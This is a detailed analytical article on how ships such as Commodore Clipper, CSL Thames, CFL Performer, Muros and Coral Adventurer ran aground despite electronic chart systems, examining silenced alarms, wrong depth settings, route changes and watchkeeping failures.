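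The allowance for squat was, if anything, too small. The poster's figure was for 12 knots in about 10 m of water, but the ferry was doing 18 knots. A consultant the company later hired estimated the squat at 1.46 m. Squat grows with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the consultant's estimate would have been less than 0.4 m, and the ship might just have cleared the rock.

The officers knew about squat. Off Portsmouth, where the seabed shelves gently, the ship vibrated as the water became shallower, and the crew slowed down. In the Little Russel the rocks rise too steeply for the crew to get this warning. They seem to have learned to respond to the vibration without learning to calculate squat.

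The tide was also unusually low, at 0.8 m at 1509, six minutes before the grounding. High water that evening was 9.9 m, enough to put more than 14 m of water over the same rock. A crew who passed through every day could cross many of these shoals safely for most of the tide, and a year of tracking data showed that the ship routinely left the approved route further down the channel. MAIB blamed the repetitive schedule for complacency, which it defined as "repeated exposure to risk without consequence".

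The request to arrive early made little difference to the depth of water, because the tide rises slowly around low water. Assuming a smooth curve between that day's low and high water, another half-hour would have added only about 0.2 m. Slowing down might have helped more, because the ship would have squatted less. The safer choices were to wait several hours or to use the Big Russel, a wider and deeper channel on the other side of Herm, which would have added 4 nautical miles, or about 13 minutes at 18 knots. Nobody considered either because nobody had calculated the clearance under the keel.

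### What the ECDIS was set to do

The ship had one ECDIS, a Transas Navi-Sailor 4000. It had been the primary means of navigation since August 2013, with paper charts as a backup. All the deck officers had completed the required general and model-specific ECDIS courses.

The safety depth was 7 m, which met the 6.3 m limit but not the 7.5 m limit that allows for survey error. The safety contour was 5 m, the same as the ship's draught, with nothing added for squat or clearance. A 5 m contour doesn't enclose a shoal charted at 5.2 m, so if the chart had a 5 m contour, the ECDIS would have treated the rock as safe water. The look-ahead zone was switched off. The company's manual warned that without it, the depth alarms would activate only when the ship reached the danger, "which in most cases will be too late".

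The cross-track distance (XTD) limits were the best of the settings. They allowed the ship to stray 50 yards to port of its planned track, which matched the safe water on that side, and 120 yards to starboard. The ship left this corridor at 1504, and the XTD alarm stayed active until the grounding more than 11 minutes later. The alarm made no sound. It appeared on a display beside the master's chair, which the chief officer couldn't read from his seat.

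MAIB's *Grounding and flooding of ro-ro ferry Commodore Clipper* (2015), an online summary of the case, lists as one safety issue that "warnings were ignored and the audible alarm was disabled". Disabling the alarm surely made the warnings easier to ignore, particularly for officers navigating by looking out of the window.

### Why the company turned off the sound

After the ECDIS became the primary means of navigation, crews throughout the fleet found its frequent audible alarms seriously distracting, especially near harbours, and the masters complained. The company, Condor Marine Services, judged that navigation would be safer without the distraction, so it allowed its ships to silence the alarms, which still appeared on the screen.

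International standards require the sound, so its removal made the equipment non-compliant. Condor didn't tell the Bahamas, where the ship was registered.

Auditors and inspectors examined the ship seven times between March 2013 and the accident without reporting a navigational fault. These were two internal audits, a safety-management audit by the classification society DNV, an annual inspection for the Bahamas, and three port state control inspections, which governments carry out on foreign ships that visit their ports. Four of the seven took place after the ECDIS became the primary means of navigation. DNV's surveyor visited on 3 June 2014, six weeks before the grounding, and found the bridge procedures satisfactory, including the maintenance and testing of equipment. Condor's auditors had reported in May that teamwork on the bridge was of a high standard.

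Internal auditors had little reason to report a practice that the company had approved. MAIB suggested that many outside inspectors had limited experience of ECDIS, and that a team using a screen is harder to assess than one using paper charts.

The investigators agreed with Condor that constant alarms distract a bridge team, and that silencing them can help in pilotage waters, the confined approaches to a port, when several officers are already alert. They objected to the sound being off everywhere. On the day of the grounding, a single officer had charge of the navigation for about five hours in open sea, between the master's handover off Portsmouth and the chief officer's arrival on the bridge for the approach. If that officer was tired or distracted, an audible alarm might have been the only thing to rouse him.

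MAIB's *Annual Report 2015* (2016) lists Condor's response to the recommendation that crews adjust the safety contour and observe all alarms. The company explained why it did not have officers turn the sound off near port and on again afterwards. To change the sound setting, an officer had to take the ship's only ECDIS out of navigation mode, and the company considered it undesirable to do this twice on each passage. It therefore saw its options as keeping the sound on or off for the whole passage, and chose to keep it off until the makers reduced the number of alarms.

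This is a better argument than annoyance, since nobody wants to lose the main chart at the entrance to a rocky channel. But the officers could have changed the setting well outside the channel. With a second ECDIS, they could presumably have changed the setting on one while navigating by the other. Condor could also have asked the Bahamas to approve the arrangement, which would have let somebody outside the company test the argument. And the company hadn't dealt with the settings. The approved routes had no XTD limits, the officers never routinely adjusted the safety depth or contour for the tide, and the master's standing orders dated from 2007, before the ship had an ECDIS. Some of the unwanted alarms may well have come from these omissions. Steamship Mutual's *The Importance of ECDIS Training and Good Watch-keeping Practices* advises that company and master's orders should specify how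 crews control such settings.

In its reply to Condor, MAIB treated the company's position as a sign of a wider problem, because much of the industry appeared to have little faith in ECDIS alarms. Later surveys of crews provide evidence on how common that distrust is.

When the investigation report came out in August 2015, the BBC's *Commodore Clipper grounding* quoted Captain Fran Collins of Condor Ferries: "We have already implemented all the recommendations in the report". Yet in June 2016 the recommendation on settings and alarms was only "partially accepted", and the company was still defending its practice of keeping the alarms silent for the whole passage. MAIB's *Annual Report 2016* lists the recommendation as "appropriate action implemented" by April 2017 but does not explain whether Condor had turned the sound back on.

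### Would a working alarm have prevented the grounding?

The XTD alarm had the best chance of preventing the grounding. Its port limit was correct, and a ship that stayed inside it would have missed the rock. The chief officer, who couldn't see the ECDIS, and the officer of the watch, who was outside on the bridge wing, would both have heard an audible alarm. MAIB thought it could have prompted them to act if they had understood that crossing the limit meant danger.

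However, the alarm would have started at 1504, when the ship was about 3.5 nautical miles from the rock. Somebody would very likely have acknowledged it within seconds. On Ovit's Maris 900, an acknowledged alarm stayed quiet while the ship was outside its limit. If the Transas worked the same way, the officers would have heard nothing more as they approached the Roustel. If the alarm kept sounding, they would have had 11 minutes of noise during the hardest part of the approach, which was what the masters had complained about.

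Besides, the master already knew he was off his track, which is what the alarm would have indicated, and he was correcting it. He thought he had room because he had compared 6.2 m with 6.0 m and decided that the shoal didn't matter.

The depth alarms would have been poor at distinguishing safe water from unsafe, even with the correct safety contour. If the officers had entered that value, 6.3 m, the ECDIS would have used the next deeper contour on the chart, 10 m, and the Little Russel would have looked impassable. The look-ahead zone could not be narrower than 200 yards to either side, four times the width of the safe water to port. The investigators reconstructed the display and found that the zone would have set off an alarm even with the ship exactly on the recommended line.

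The officers could have drawn their own danger line on the chart at 6.3 m. They had taken a course that taught this, but nobody did it on board. A hand-drawn line would have given the most accurate picture of the channel, but only for one height of tide. The tide there can rise by 9 m in six hours, so a line left over from an earlier passage could be dangerous. Even with the line in place, the look-ahead alarm would have sounded on the safe track.

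So restoring the sound alone would probably not have prevented the grounding. The crew needed a plan that showed how little water they had on each side. With that plan, they would have agreed beforehand that the XTD alarm meant the ship had reached its limit of 50 yards to port and had to turn immediately. An officer watching the leading marks or the radar, which showed the distance off track, could have given the same warning. The margin would still have been very thin, because the survey's grade allowed for a position error of 50 m as well as an error in depth, and 50 yards is only 46 m.

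On Ovit, by contrast, an alarm would have alerted the watchkeeper to something he didn't know, while he still had plenty of time and room to turn.

### Silence after the impact

When the ship shuddered, the master reduced power, turned to port and told the other two officers to look astern. They saw nothing unusual. No alarm was sounding, and the steering and engines worked normally, so he went back to full sea speed.

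The master then telephoned the chief engineer, who told him the vibration was worse than any he had experienced. The master assured him the water had been deep enough and suggested the propellers had picked up something like a string of fishing pots. He told the chief officer that the ship could safely have passed even closer to the Roustel.

MAIB concluded that the lack of alarms helped to sustain this belief. But the bridge would have been just as quiet whether the ship had hit a rock or a string of fishing pots, so the silence was not evidence that she was undamaged. The ECDIS alarms had no sound, the echo sounder alarm was set to 0 m, and the empty spaces in the double bottom, where water was coming in, had no flood alarms.

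The normal steering and engines were somewhat better evidence that the ship hadn't grounded, because a grounding can damage propellers and rudders. But the rocks had missed both, and the ballast tanks they holed were already full of water, so the damage didn't affect the ship's stability. The master also had evidence of a grounding in the chief engineer's description, the shallow water on the chart, and the lack of any sign of fishing pots. His earlier calculation that the ship couldn't touch the shoal seems to have outweighed all of this. He took the alarms' silence as confirmation, although the officers had never set up the alarms to test that calculation.

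The crew didn't check the hull, inform the coastguard or tell the passengers. The ship continued towards the harbour, passing within 100 yards of another rock and then over the edge of a second shoal, also charted at 5.2 m. In port, the crew unloaded the vehicles, held their lifeboat drill and began loading for the next voyage.

The divers found the damage at about 1700, an hour and three-quarters after the grounding, during the inspection that the master had hurried to make time for. He had asked them to look at the propellers, and the chief engineer also told them to search for damage. Without that appointment, the ferry might well have put to sea again with passengers on board and holes in its hull. MAIB found that Ovit's watchkeeper took 19 minutes to realise that his ship was aground, but Ovit, unlike the ferry, had stopped.

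The ferry was out of service for a month. Condor gave the chief officer's position its own ECDIS display, planned flood alarms for the empty spaces in the double bottom, and issued guidance on calculating squat. It also barred its conventional ferries from the Little Russel unless the tide was at least 4.0 m. That tide puts at least 8.0 m of water over the 5.2 m shoal, even if the chart overstates the shoal's depth by the full 1.2 m. The ferry needs 7.2 m, using the poster's figure for squat. The officers can check this before they leave Portsmouth.

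## CSL Thames, 2011: avoiding a ship and running into shallow water

In August 2011 the third officer of the bulk carrier CSL Thames left a good route on purpose because he thought a yacht was in the way. Fifteen minutes later the ship hit the bottom at 12 knots, in daylight and good visibility.

CSL Thames was 175 m long and was taking 28,962 tonnes of aggregates from Glensanda, in western Scotland, to Wilhelmshaven in Germany. Its crew navigated by ECDIS and didn't need paper charts. Its route to sea went through the Sound of Mull, a strait between the Isle of Mull and the mainland. MAIB's *Grounding of CSL Thames in the Sound of Mull* (2012) describes the sound as easy for the small coastal vessels that use it regularly, but a ship the size of CSL Thames had much less room to spare.

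### Three small turns

At 1006 the master put the third officer in control of the ship, which was on autopilot and heading 290°. The master turned up the music on a portable CD player and went to the communications desk at the back of the bridge to send routine departure messages. A helmsman stayed on the bridge.

The next leg of the planned route was 314°, a turn of 24° to starboard. At 1010 the third officer saw on the ECDIS that the turn was about a mile ahead, or five minutes away. He could also see a yacht off the starboard bow. He assumed that it would come down the sound on roughly the opposite course to his next leg and meet the ship head on, and he wanted to pass with the yacht on his port side. He began the turn early and made it slowly, by adjusting the autopilot.

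When he picked up the yacht on the radar, it bore 318.5°. To leave it to port he had to point the ship to the right of that bearing, so he kept turning past 314°. Then he saw a second small vessel ahead and turned a little more to leave it to port as well.

| Time | Heading | Window and radar | ECDIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | 290° | Yacht on the starboard bow | Next turn about 1 mile ahead; the third officer's last look |
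| 1014 | Passing 308° | Yacht 3.6 miles away | Not watched |
| 1018 | 321°, then 324° | Small vessel 1 mile away, right ahead | Shallow-water alarm appears, without sound |
| 1023 | About 324° | Small vessel clear to port; yacht 1 mile ahead | Not watched |
| 1025 | Aground | Yacht still ahead | Master looks and sees that the ship is aground |

By the end, the ship was pointing only 10° to the right of its planned course. But it covered 1.4 nautical miles in the last seven minutes at 12 knots, and a 10° error over that distance moves a ship about a quarter of a nautical mile sideways. The early turn had already cut the corner and put the ship to the right of the new leg. No single course change looked like a decision to leave the channel, and the last was only 3°.

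The third officer did not need to take avoiding action. MAIB worked out from the radar recording that both vessels would have passed clear on his starboard side if he had kept to the planned route. The international collision regulations required him to determine whether a risk of collision existed before he acted, but he acted on a guess about where the yacht would go. A radar can calculate the closest point of approach (CPA), which is how near another ship will pass if neither changes course or speed. While CSL Thames was still on 290°, though, the radar would have calculated the CPA for that course, which the ship was about to leave, and he needed the CPA for 314°.

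The grounding lasted 16 seconds, and the vibration brought the master running to the ECDIS. He ordered the wheel hard to port, which was towards the yacht. The yacht turned to port too, and the two vessels narrowly missed each other.

The rock left a 3-metre fracture in the bottom of an empty ballast tank, which began to flood. Nobody was hurt and nothing leaked into the sea. The ship's pumps could keep up with the water, but the master sent three of the crew into the tank to assess the damage while the ship was under way. MAIB called this an unnecessary risk. CSL Thames reached Wilhelmshaven under its own power, unloaded, and went into dry dock. It was back in service on 27 August, 18 days after the accident.

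### Two tasks on two screens

A safe course has to pass clear of other ships and stay in deep enough water. In the open sea the water is rarely too shallow, so an officer can usually choose a course by looking at the traffic alone. MAIB accepted that a turn to starboard might have been appropriate in the open sea, but in the Sound of Mull the water to starboard soon became too shallow.

The third officer could see the traffic through the window and on the starboard radar, but he had to turn to his right to check the water depth on the ECDIS. Radar shows vessels and coastlines, not depth. Each small turn therefore took the ship further clear of the traffic he was watching while bringing it closer to the shallow water shown on the ECDIS, which he wasn't watching. Any aid that recommends manoeuvres from traffic alone, including an AI one, would also fail to account for depth.

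Several ECDIS functions should have closed this gap. The simplest was the ship's projected track, drawn on the chart. If he had looked at it at any time after 1018, he would have seen where the ship was going.

The cross-track distance (XTD) limit was 0.2 nautical miles on either side of the route. Based on the headings and times in MAIB's account, and ignoring any tidal stream, the ship was roughly 0.2 miles to the right of the new leg at 1018 and 0.4 miles when it grounded. So it had probably crossed the limit by the time the shallow-water alarm appeared, or soon after. MAIB doesn't mention an XTD alarm, but one would also have been silent.

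Even with sound, this alarm is awkward for an officer who is avoiding another ship, because he already knows that he has left the route. The *Maritime Safety Awareness Bulletin* from AMSA, the Australian regulator, advises varying the limits with the hazards on each leg and making them wide enough for collision-avoidance manoeuvres. In a narrow strait it may be impossible to do both, and a limit set at the edge of the safe water is surely better, even if the alarm goes off during a perfectly good turn.

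The look-ahead zone was the best placed of these functions to give a warning, because it searches the water the ship is heading for, regardless of the planned route. On CSL Thames it reached ten minutes ahead and 1° to either side of the ship's track. At 12 knots, the zone was 2 nautical miles long and about 130 m wide at its far end, less than the length of the ship. A zone this narrow avoids constant alarms in a strait, but it detects only what is almost directly ahead. The ship was within ten minutes of the rock by 1015, but the alarm did not appear until about 1018, when the extra turns had pointed the ship at the rock.

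That still left seven minutes. An audible alarm would have ruled out a turn to starboard just as a vessel appeared right ahead, leaving the third officer no easy way out. He would have had to slow down, call the master over, or turn back to port and work out how to pass two vessels. But he would have known that he had to avoid shallow water as well as traffic.

**The safety contour** was also wrong. MAIB gives the figures for the depth at which the ship would touch the bottom:

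*charted depth = draught + squat − height of tide = 10.63 + 0.9 − 1.4 = 10.13 m*

The safety contour was set to 10 m, 13 cm less than the depth at which the ship would touch bottom. The ship could therefore run aground in water that the ECDIS counted as safe.

It is less clear how much this error contributed. The visual alarm still came on seven minutes before the grounding. The Nautical Institute's *Improper bridge procedures and ECDIS use caused grounding* (2012), a digest of the MAIB report, describes the shore as steep-to, meaning that the seabed drops away quickly. Depth contours lie close together on such a shore, so a deeper one would probably have triggered the alarm only slightly earlier. The missing sound mattered far more here, though on a gently shelving coast the contour error could have removed most of the ship's warning.

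Another way to join the two tasks is to put them on one screen. IMO's 2022 standards allow but don't require an ECDIS to display radar targets and the positions that other ships broadcast. DMAIB found that crews with a combined display generally thought it improved their awareness, although nearly all still treated the radar's plotting function as their main tool for avoiding collisions. The managers of CSL Thames took the simpler step of moving the main ECDIS next to the starboard radar, so that an officer could read both while facing forward.

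### An alarm that nobody missed

The ECDIS had no speaker or buzzer of its own and had originally sounded its alarms through a central alarm system on the bridge. After the accident, investigators found the two disconnected. Neither the master nor the other officers had asked why the ECDIS never made a sound. On Ovit, by contrast, the officers knew that their alarm did not work, and on Commodore Clipper the company had approved leaving the alarm silent.

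The Nautical Institute also states that past crews were unaware of the disconnection. MAIB's report doesn't support this, as it covers only the officers on board at the time. Somebody on an earlier crew may well have disconnected the alarm to stop the noise. That would make the silence another result of alarm fatigue, even though the later officers had never heard the alarm.

MAIB attributed the lack of curiosity to a poor understanding of the system's safety features, their value, or both. Every officer had taken a 40-hour general ECDIS course that followed IMO's model syllabus. None had been trained on the ship's particular system, though no international rule then required such training, and the managers had issued no instructions for using it.

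The settings may have helped to hide the fault. The look-ahead zone was so thin and the contour so shallow that the officers had little reason to expect frequent alarms, and a quiet ECDIS would have seemed normal.

The third officer had been on board since March and knew that the look-ahead zone was designed to detect danger and raise an alarm. MAIB concluded that this was partly why he "felt no obligation" to check the ship's position during the last 15 minutes. This is automation bias, and knowing about the feature may have left him worse off than not knowing about it.

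A working alarm might have failed as well, because the music was so loud that he might not have heard it.

### Could it have happened with paper charts?

Some people thought the ECDIS got too much of the blame. In *PEC “Any Deck Officer”?*, an article for British maritime pilots, JCB pointed out that a sideways glance would have revealed the ship's position even without an alarm, and that a rocky coast ahead should worry anyone looking out of the window. He was right about the glance, although the third officer's inexperience also suited his campaign against a law that made it easier for junior officers to take ships through pilotage waters without a pilot.

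He also asked why MAIB hadn't mentioned parallel indexing, in which an officer draws a line on the radar parallel to the planned track and watches whether the echo of a fixed object, such as a headland, moves along it. If the echo leaves the line, the ship has left its track. It is a good question, because parallel indexing would have let the third officer do both tasks on the screen he was already watching, without the ECDIS.

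Much of MAIB's evidence fits this reading. The third officer, who had about 15 months' experience as a watchkeeper, altered course on an assumption without first checking the water. The master had left him alone in a narrow strait to send messages that could have waited. At 1021 the third officer sounded two long blasts on the whistle, a signal with no meaning in the collision regulations for that situation, and the master still didn't come over. All of these failures could have happened without an electronic chart. MAIB's *Bridge watchkeeping safety study* (2004) examined accidents that poor watchkeeping had caused between 1994 and 2003, years before ships had to carry an ECDIS.

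A closer comparison is MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of mv Maersk Kendal* (2010). In September 2009 this 300 m container ship turned to starboard in the Singapore Strait to pass behind other ships, first to about 265° and then to 273°, and ran onto a reef. Its official charts were on paper. The ship's plan required the officers to plot positions often enough to get two fixes before reaching the nearest danger, but the last position on the chart was 25 minutes old. The shore traffic service repeatedly told the ship to slow down and then warned of shallow water ahead. The chief officer replied "OK sir", and the ship grounded about two minutes later.

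So officers can run into shallow water while avoiding ships even when paper is their official chart. Maersk Kendal is weaker evidence about paper charts themselves, because it also had two ECDIS, which the chief officer was using to follow the ship's position. The master also seems to have known about the reef. He planned to turn away after the last ship had passed, but waited too long.

The main evidence that the ECDIS made a difference is that nobody looked at it for 15 minutes. MAIB argued that its live position display removed the need to keep plotting, and that the expectation of an alarm removed the worry. Officers with paper charts skip plotting too, as on Maersk Kendal, but they can at least see that the chart is out of date.

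It is also possible that the third officer was too busy. MSIU's *MV Umm Salal* (2018), by Malta's accident investigators, explains a very similar grounding this way. In April 2017 the officer of the watch on a 366 m container ship off Malaysia turned 5° and then another 10° to starboard because he thought two ships would pass too close. He followed the situation only on the radar, and his ship ran aground on soft mud 11 minutes after he first noticed the other two. Somebody had turned off the ECDIS alarms to stop them sounding continuously. The investigators concluded that the traffic had kept him from shifting his attention to the ECDIS, and that the immediate cause of the grounding was that he had to do everything almost alone.

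The point about workload is fair, but it doesn't quite excuse either officer. The officer on Umm Salal had about two minutes to look something up for the chief engineer. The officer on CSL Thames had four minutes between starting his turn and picking up the yacht on radar, and could have checked how much water he had to starboard in a few seconds.

Poor watchkeeping therefore better explains why CSL Thames turned towards the rock, which could have happened with any kind of chart. The ECDIS matters more in explaining why the ship kept going. At 1018, with 1.4 nautical miles to go, the ECDIS detected the danger, whereas a paper chart could not have warned the third officer. But its alarm was disconnected, so the warning appeared only on the screen, which he had stopped looking at because he trusted the ECDIS to alert him.

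## CFL Performer and Muros: routes changed under way over Haisborough Sand

The cargo ships CFL Performer and Muros ran aground on Haisborough Sand in May 2008 and December 2016, respectively. Their officers were following the route on the screen, whereas the third officer of CSL Thames had left a safe one. On both cargo ships, somebody had changed the route during the voyage, and the new one crossed the sand.

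Haisborough Sand lies parallel to the Norfolk coast in eastern England. It is 10 miles long and a mile wide, with buoys to the north, south and west, and a few patches dry out at low tide. Most of the sand has a charted depth of well under 5 m, and both ships drew about 6 m. Once on their new routes, they were bound to run aground unless somebody noticed the mistake.

### Five minutes' work on CFL Performer

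CFL Performer was carrying bauxite from Suriname to Grimsby. At about 2100 on 11 May the master called the chief officer to the bridge, because the ship had to reach the pilot station an hour earlier than planned or risk missing high water. The chief officer drew a new route on the ECDIS at a display scale of 1:100,000, and the master helped him choose the waypoints.

The chief officer then looked along each leg for dangers. He noticed the ship would leave a green buoy near Haisborough Sand to port, but he didn't investigate. The buoy marks the western side of the sand, so a northbound ship with the buoy to port is on the wrong side. The whole job took about five minutes, according to MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of CFL Performer* (2008).

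The second officer took over the watch at noon the next day and spent much of it planning the last part of the voyage and preparing files for two audits. An alarm alerted him as the ship neared each waypoint, and he turned at 1403 and again at 1550. The second turn put the ship on a course toward the sand. He presumed that the ship was safe as long as it stayed within 185 m of the planned route, the factory setting for the cross-track distance (XTD) limit. The alarms worked properly, but they could only help him follow the route.

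Shortly after 1615 the master, in his cabin, felt the ship's vibration change and told the second officer to check the depth. The second officer looked at the ECDIS and reported no cause for concern. By 1619 the ship had almost stopped. He changed the display scale to 1:50,000 and saw that the charted depth was less than the ship's draught. The chief officer had changed the route about 19 hours earlier, and the ship had made its last turn 29 minutes earlier.

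The master put the propeller astern, and the ship came off after 15 minutes without damage. British inspectors detained it in Grimsby, partly because none of the navigating officers had been trained on the ECDIS. The Nautical Institute titled its 2009 abridgement of the MAIB report *ECDIS-assisted grounding*, an early use of the nickname.

The ECDIS, a Furuno FEA-2107, had a safety contour of 30 m, five times the ship's draught. Nobody had set a look-ahead zone, which Furuno calls a watch vector, so the contour alarm never sounded during the voyage. Nobody had used the route check either. The officers didn't know what these functions were for or how to use them, and the operations manual was over 600 pages long.

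The Furuno constantly displayed a warning in red, but the colour gave the officers no way to tell the new, dangerous route from the original one. The name of an unchecked route appeared in red, as did the stretches where the route crossed the safety contour. The original route's name had also been red, and the officers had followed that route safely across the Atlantic. Any route into a port has to cross the 30 m contour somewhere, so even a safe one would have had red stretches.

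The installer had trained the ship's first master, chief officer and second officer in November 2007, in two sessions of four to five hours. Six months later all three had left, and nobody had trained their replacements. MAIB concluded that the officers operated the ECDIS in a "very basic and inherently dangerous manner", and called for compulsory training with a practical assessment.

### Four waypoints on Muros

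Muros was taking fertiliser from Teesport, in north-east England, to Rochefort in France. Its electronic chart system was a Maris 900, the same model as Ovit's, and the ship carried no paper charts. The second officer had planned the route in port, and the master signed the plan after the ship had sailed. When he reviewed it again on his evening watch, he realised that it went through the North Hinder junction. He was more familiar with a shorter route through the Sunk, a traffic separation scheme further west.

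When the second officer arrived for the midnight watch at 2350, the master told her to change the route. He left the bridge at about 0010. She dragged four waypoints west with the mouse, then scrolled along the new line from south to north.

Near a shoal called Cross Sand, the line appeared to run close to the safety contour, but when she zoomed in, she found it was more than a mile clear. At Haisborough Sand the line again appeared close to the contour. She assumed the margin would be similar and didn't zoom in.

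MAIB repeated her check on a Maris 900 and found that the two views of Cross Sand came from different chart cells. The zoomed-out view used a 1:700,000 cell, on which the route crossed the 10 m contour, while the zoomed-in view used a 1:90,000 cell, on which the contour was over 2 miles away. Because the coarse chart had given her a false alarm at Cross Sand, she took the real danger at Haisborough Sand for another false alarm.

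When she saved the route, the ECDIS automatically ran its route check and listed over 3,000 warnings, including the risk of grounding on Haisborough Sand. The check had covered the whole voyage from berth to berth. She assumed the warnings mostly concerned the approaches to the two ports, closed the window and activated the new route. At 0025 she adjusted the autopilot to follow it.

At 0208 she turned the ship to 146°, and the projected course on the screen now pointed at the edge of the sand. The ship crossed the safety contour at about 0218. Two minutes later she noticed that the speed had dropped from about 10 knots to 9 and thought it odd, since the wind and sea hadn't changed. At 0248, 2 hours and 23 minutes after she had put the ship on the new route, it slowed sharply. She called the master and told him the speed was 0.8 knots and she didn't know why.

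Muros had grounded about an hour before low water. The master couldn't get it off then or at the next high water, and salvors refloated it with tugs six days after the grounding. The rudder was damaged, so a tug towed the ship to Rotterdam for repair.

The depth settings on Muros were much better than on CFL Performer. The safety contour was set to 8.5 m, which the ECDIS rounded up to the 10 m line on the chart. At night the display showed water inside that line in blue and water outside it in black, and the master's rule was to stay out of the blue area except in pilotage waters. The ship was in the blue area for half an hour before it stopped.

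The look-ahead zone was off, and the safety depth of 7 m was shallower than the safety contour, a mismatch that may also have stopped Ovit's contour alarm. Somebody had locked these settings with a password that the officers reportedly didn't know, and had disabled the alarm sound through software that normally only service engineers use. Investigators couldn't find out who had done this or when, but the crew considered the lack of alarms an advantage.

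The look-ahead time was ten minutes, so this alarm, if working, should have sounded at about 0208, just as the second officer turned towards the sand and 40 minutes before the grounding. With a sensible contour in fairly open water, there would have been few false alarms. MAIB tested four other makes of ECDIS and found that some didn't let the user turn off the look-ahead zone.

Tiredness may explain why she didn't react to the blue area. She was sitting in a comfortable chair on a quiet watch in the early hours, and the investigators thought she might have fallen asleep for brief periods. The bridge had a watch alarm that needed resetting every three minutes, but the lookout routinely reset it, so the resets didn't show that she was awake. Even if she was sleepy, the ship would presumably have passed the sand safely on its original route.

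### What eight years changed

| | CFL Performer, 2008 | Muros, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Route changed | About 2100 on 11 May | Between about 0010 and 0025 on 3 December |
| Reason | To arrive an hour earlier | A shorter route that the master knew better |
| Grounded | 1619 on 12 May | 0248 on 3 December |
| Officers' ECDIS training | None | General course and course on the model |
| Company's ECDIS instructions | None | Step-by-step procedures |
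| Safety contour | 30 m | 8.5 m, shown as 10 m |
| Look-ahead zone | Not set | Off and locked |
| Route check | Not used | Ran automatically; warnings dismissed |
| Master's part | Helped choose waypoints; didn't check the route | Ordered the change; didn't see the route |
| Outcome | Afloat in 15 minutes, no damage | Aground for six days, rudder damaged |

CFL Performer backed off the sand almost at once, while Muros got stuck on a falling tide. The ECDIS had little to do with this difference.

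Neither ship was required to carry an ECDIS. CFL Performer grounded before the requirement reached cargo ships, and Muros, at 2,998 gross tonnage, was just too small for it to apply. But both owners had chosen to do without paper charts. The change in training between the two accidents is more relevant than the change in carriage rules.

Training did make a difference to what the officers knew. Nobody on CFL Performer knew how to use the route check. Muros's second officer knew the menus well and knew that she could run the check on a single leg, but she rarely used it because so many of the dangers it listed seemed trivial. Muros also had written procedures that required the master to approve every voyage plan. An internal audit in January 2016 and an external one in March found no fault with them.

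Ignorance therefore explains much of the CFL Performer grounding but little of the Muros one. Muros's officers had most or all of what MAIB had asked for after CFL Performer, and they still sailed with an unapproved route and an ECDIS that sounded no alarms. Nobody on CFL Performer knew how to use the route check, whereas a trained officer on Muros had sensible reasons to ignore it, because a list of 3,000 warnings is nearly useless to somebody on watch.

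On both ships, the echo sounder was off, and the officer who drew the route judged its distance from the sand with the chart at too small a scale. Both second officers saw how shallow the water was only when they zoomed in after the ship had stopped.

### Why the new line escaped the checks

When a route is planned in port, the navigator is supposed to draw it, the master to approve it, and each officer of the watch to review it before taking over. In practice some of these checks are weak. Nobody checked Ovit's route properly, although the crew had planned it in advance, and Muros's master signed the original plan without noticing which way it went. But the procedure gave him a reason to look at the plan again, and he then saw that it wasn't the route he wanted, whereas nobody looked at the replacement route a second time.

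Part of the reason is that an officer using an ECDIS can move a waypoint several miles in a second, on a display that may not show the depths. On a paper chart, which has a fixed scale, the officer would have to draw the new line across the printed depths. MAIB called dragging the waypoints "a quick, pragmatic and accepted method", and it probably took only a few minutes. A change this easy doesn't feel like a new passage plan, even though it can put the ship in completely different water.

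Both masters also wanted to save time or distance. A shorter route is more likely to remove a detour that the first planner included for a reason, so these changes probably need more checking than the average route.

On Muros, the same person drew the route, checked it and monitored the ship's progress along it, so her mistake about the sand affected all three tasks. She also had to plan the route while in charge of the watch. The investigators pointed out that the master could have kept the watch until she had finished, or she could have called him back to check the route. Either would have meant perhaps 15 minutes less sleep for him.

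A second person doesn't automatically solve the problem. CFL Performer's master was there when the chief officer changed the route, but he had never used an ECDIS before joining the ship, and he had helped to choose the waypoints, which left him badly placed to find a fault in them. If the three officers kept their usual watches, each stood at least one full watch between the change and the grounding, and could have zoomed in on the route ahead.

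They had little to prompt them, because an ECDIS shows a route changed in five minutes with the same line as one the master has studied and signed. When CFL Performer's second officer took over at noon, the line was already 15 hours old and looked settled. On Muros, the clearest sign that the new route was unapproved was the missing master's signature on the paper plan, which the second officer had printed, signed and left at the back of the bridge.

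These two accidents don't prove that changing a route under way is riskier than planning it in port. Crews presumably change routes often, and accident reports don't cover the changes that go well. A navigational mistake can also put a ship on this sandbank without an ECDIS. MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Douwent* (2014) describes a ship that ran onto Haisborough Sand in February 2013 after somebody selected the wrong waypoint in the satellite receiver. The ship floated off after about an hour but lost its rudder.

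The obvious remedy is to check only the legs that have changed. If Muros's four waypoints were next to each other, moving them changed only five legs, and the warning about Haisborough Sand would have appeared in a much shorter list. The Maris 900 could already do this, but the officer had to request it.

### Coral Adventurer: a check at the wrong moment

Another solution is for the ECDIS to block any changed route until an officer has checked it. The cruise ship Coral Adventurer had a system like this when it ran onto a reef in Papua New Guinea on 27 December 2025 with 80 passengers and 44 crew on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) preliminary report, *Grounding of Coral Adventurer* (2026), gives the facts but no analysis or findings.

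The ship was approaching Dregerhafen, a sheltered bay whose only entrance is at most 120 m wide. The crew used a library of routes that the master had approved. They had two for this passage, one for the open water and one for the approach, and had run the route check on both before departure. The master had signed the plan and all the watchkeepers had countersigned it.

At 0407, seven minutes into the watch, the chief mate changed the approach route by moving one waypoint and adding another. This split a 100° turn around an island into two smaller turns, and the new route stayed close to the old one. But any change to the route cancelled the earlier route check.

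At 0512 the chief mate tried to switch to the approach route, and the ECDIS wouldn't load it. While the chief mate ran the missing check, the ship passed the point where it should have begun its turn to port. From there:

- At 0512:26 the chief mate took over from the autopilot and turned hard to get back to the track. The ship slowed, which the chief mate put down to a strong current, and increased the thrusters from 120 to 180 revolutions a minute.
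- At about 0518 the ship was back on its track, but its speed was rising to about 8 knots, compared with 5.6 knots before the turn.
- At 0519 it reached the turn that the chief mate had split in two. The autopilot turned the ship less sharply than the chief mate expected, and it ran wide to the west.
- At 0521 the chief mate took the controls again and turned harder. The ship came back across its track and kept going.
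- At 0525 the master, who had reached the bridge a minute earlier, noticed shallow water ahead. The ship hit the reef 17 seconds later at about 8.5 knots.

A tug refloated the ship on 30 December, after the passengers had left. Its hull had dents and some structural damage.

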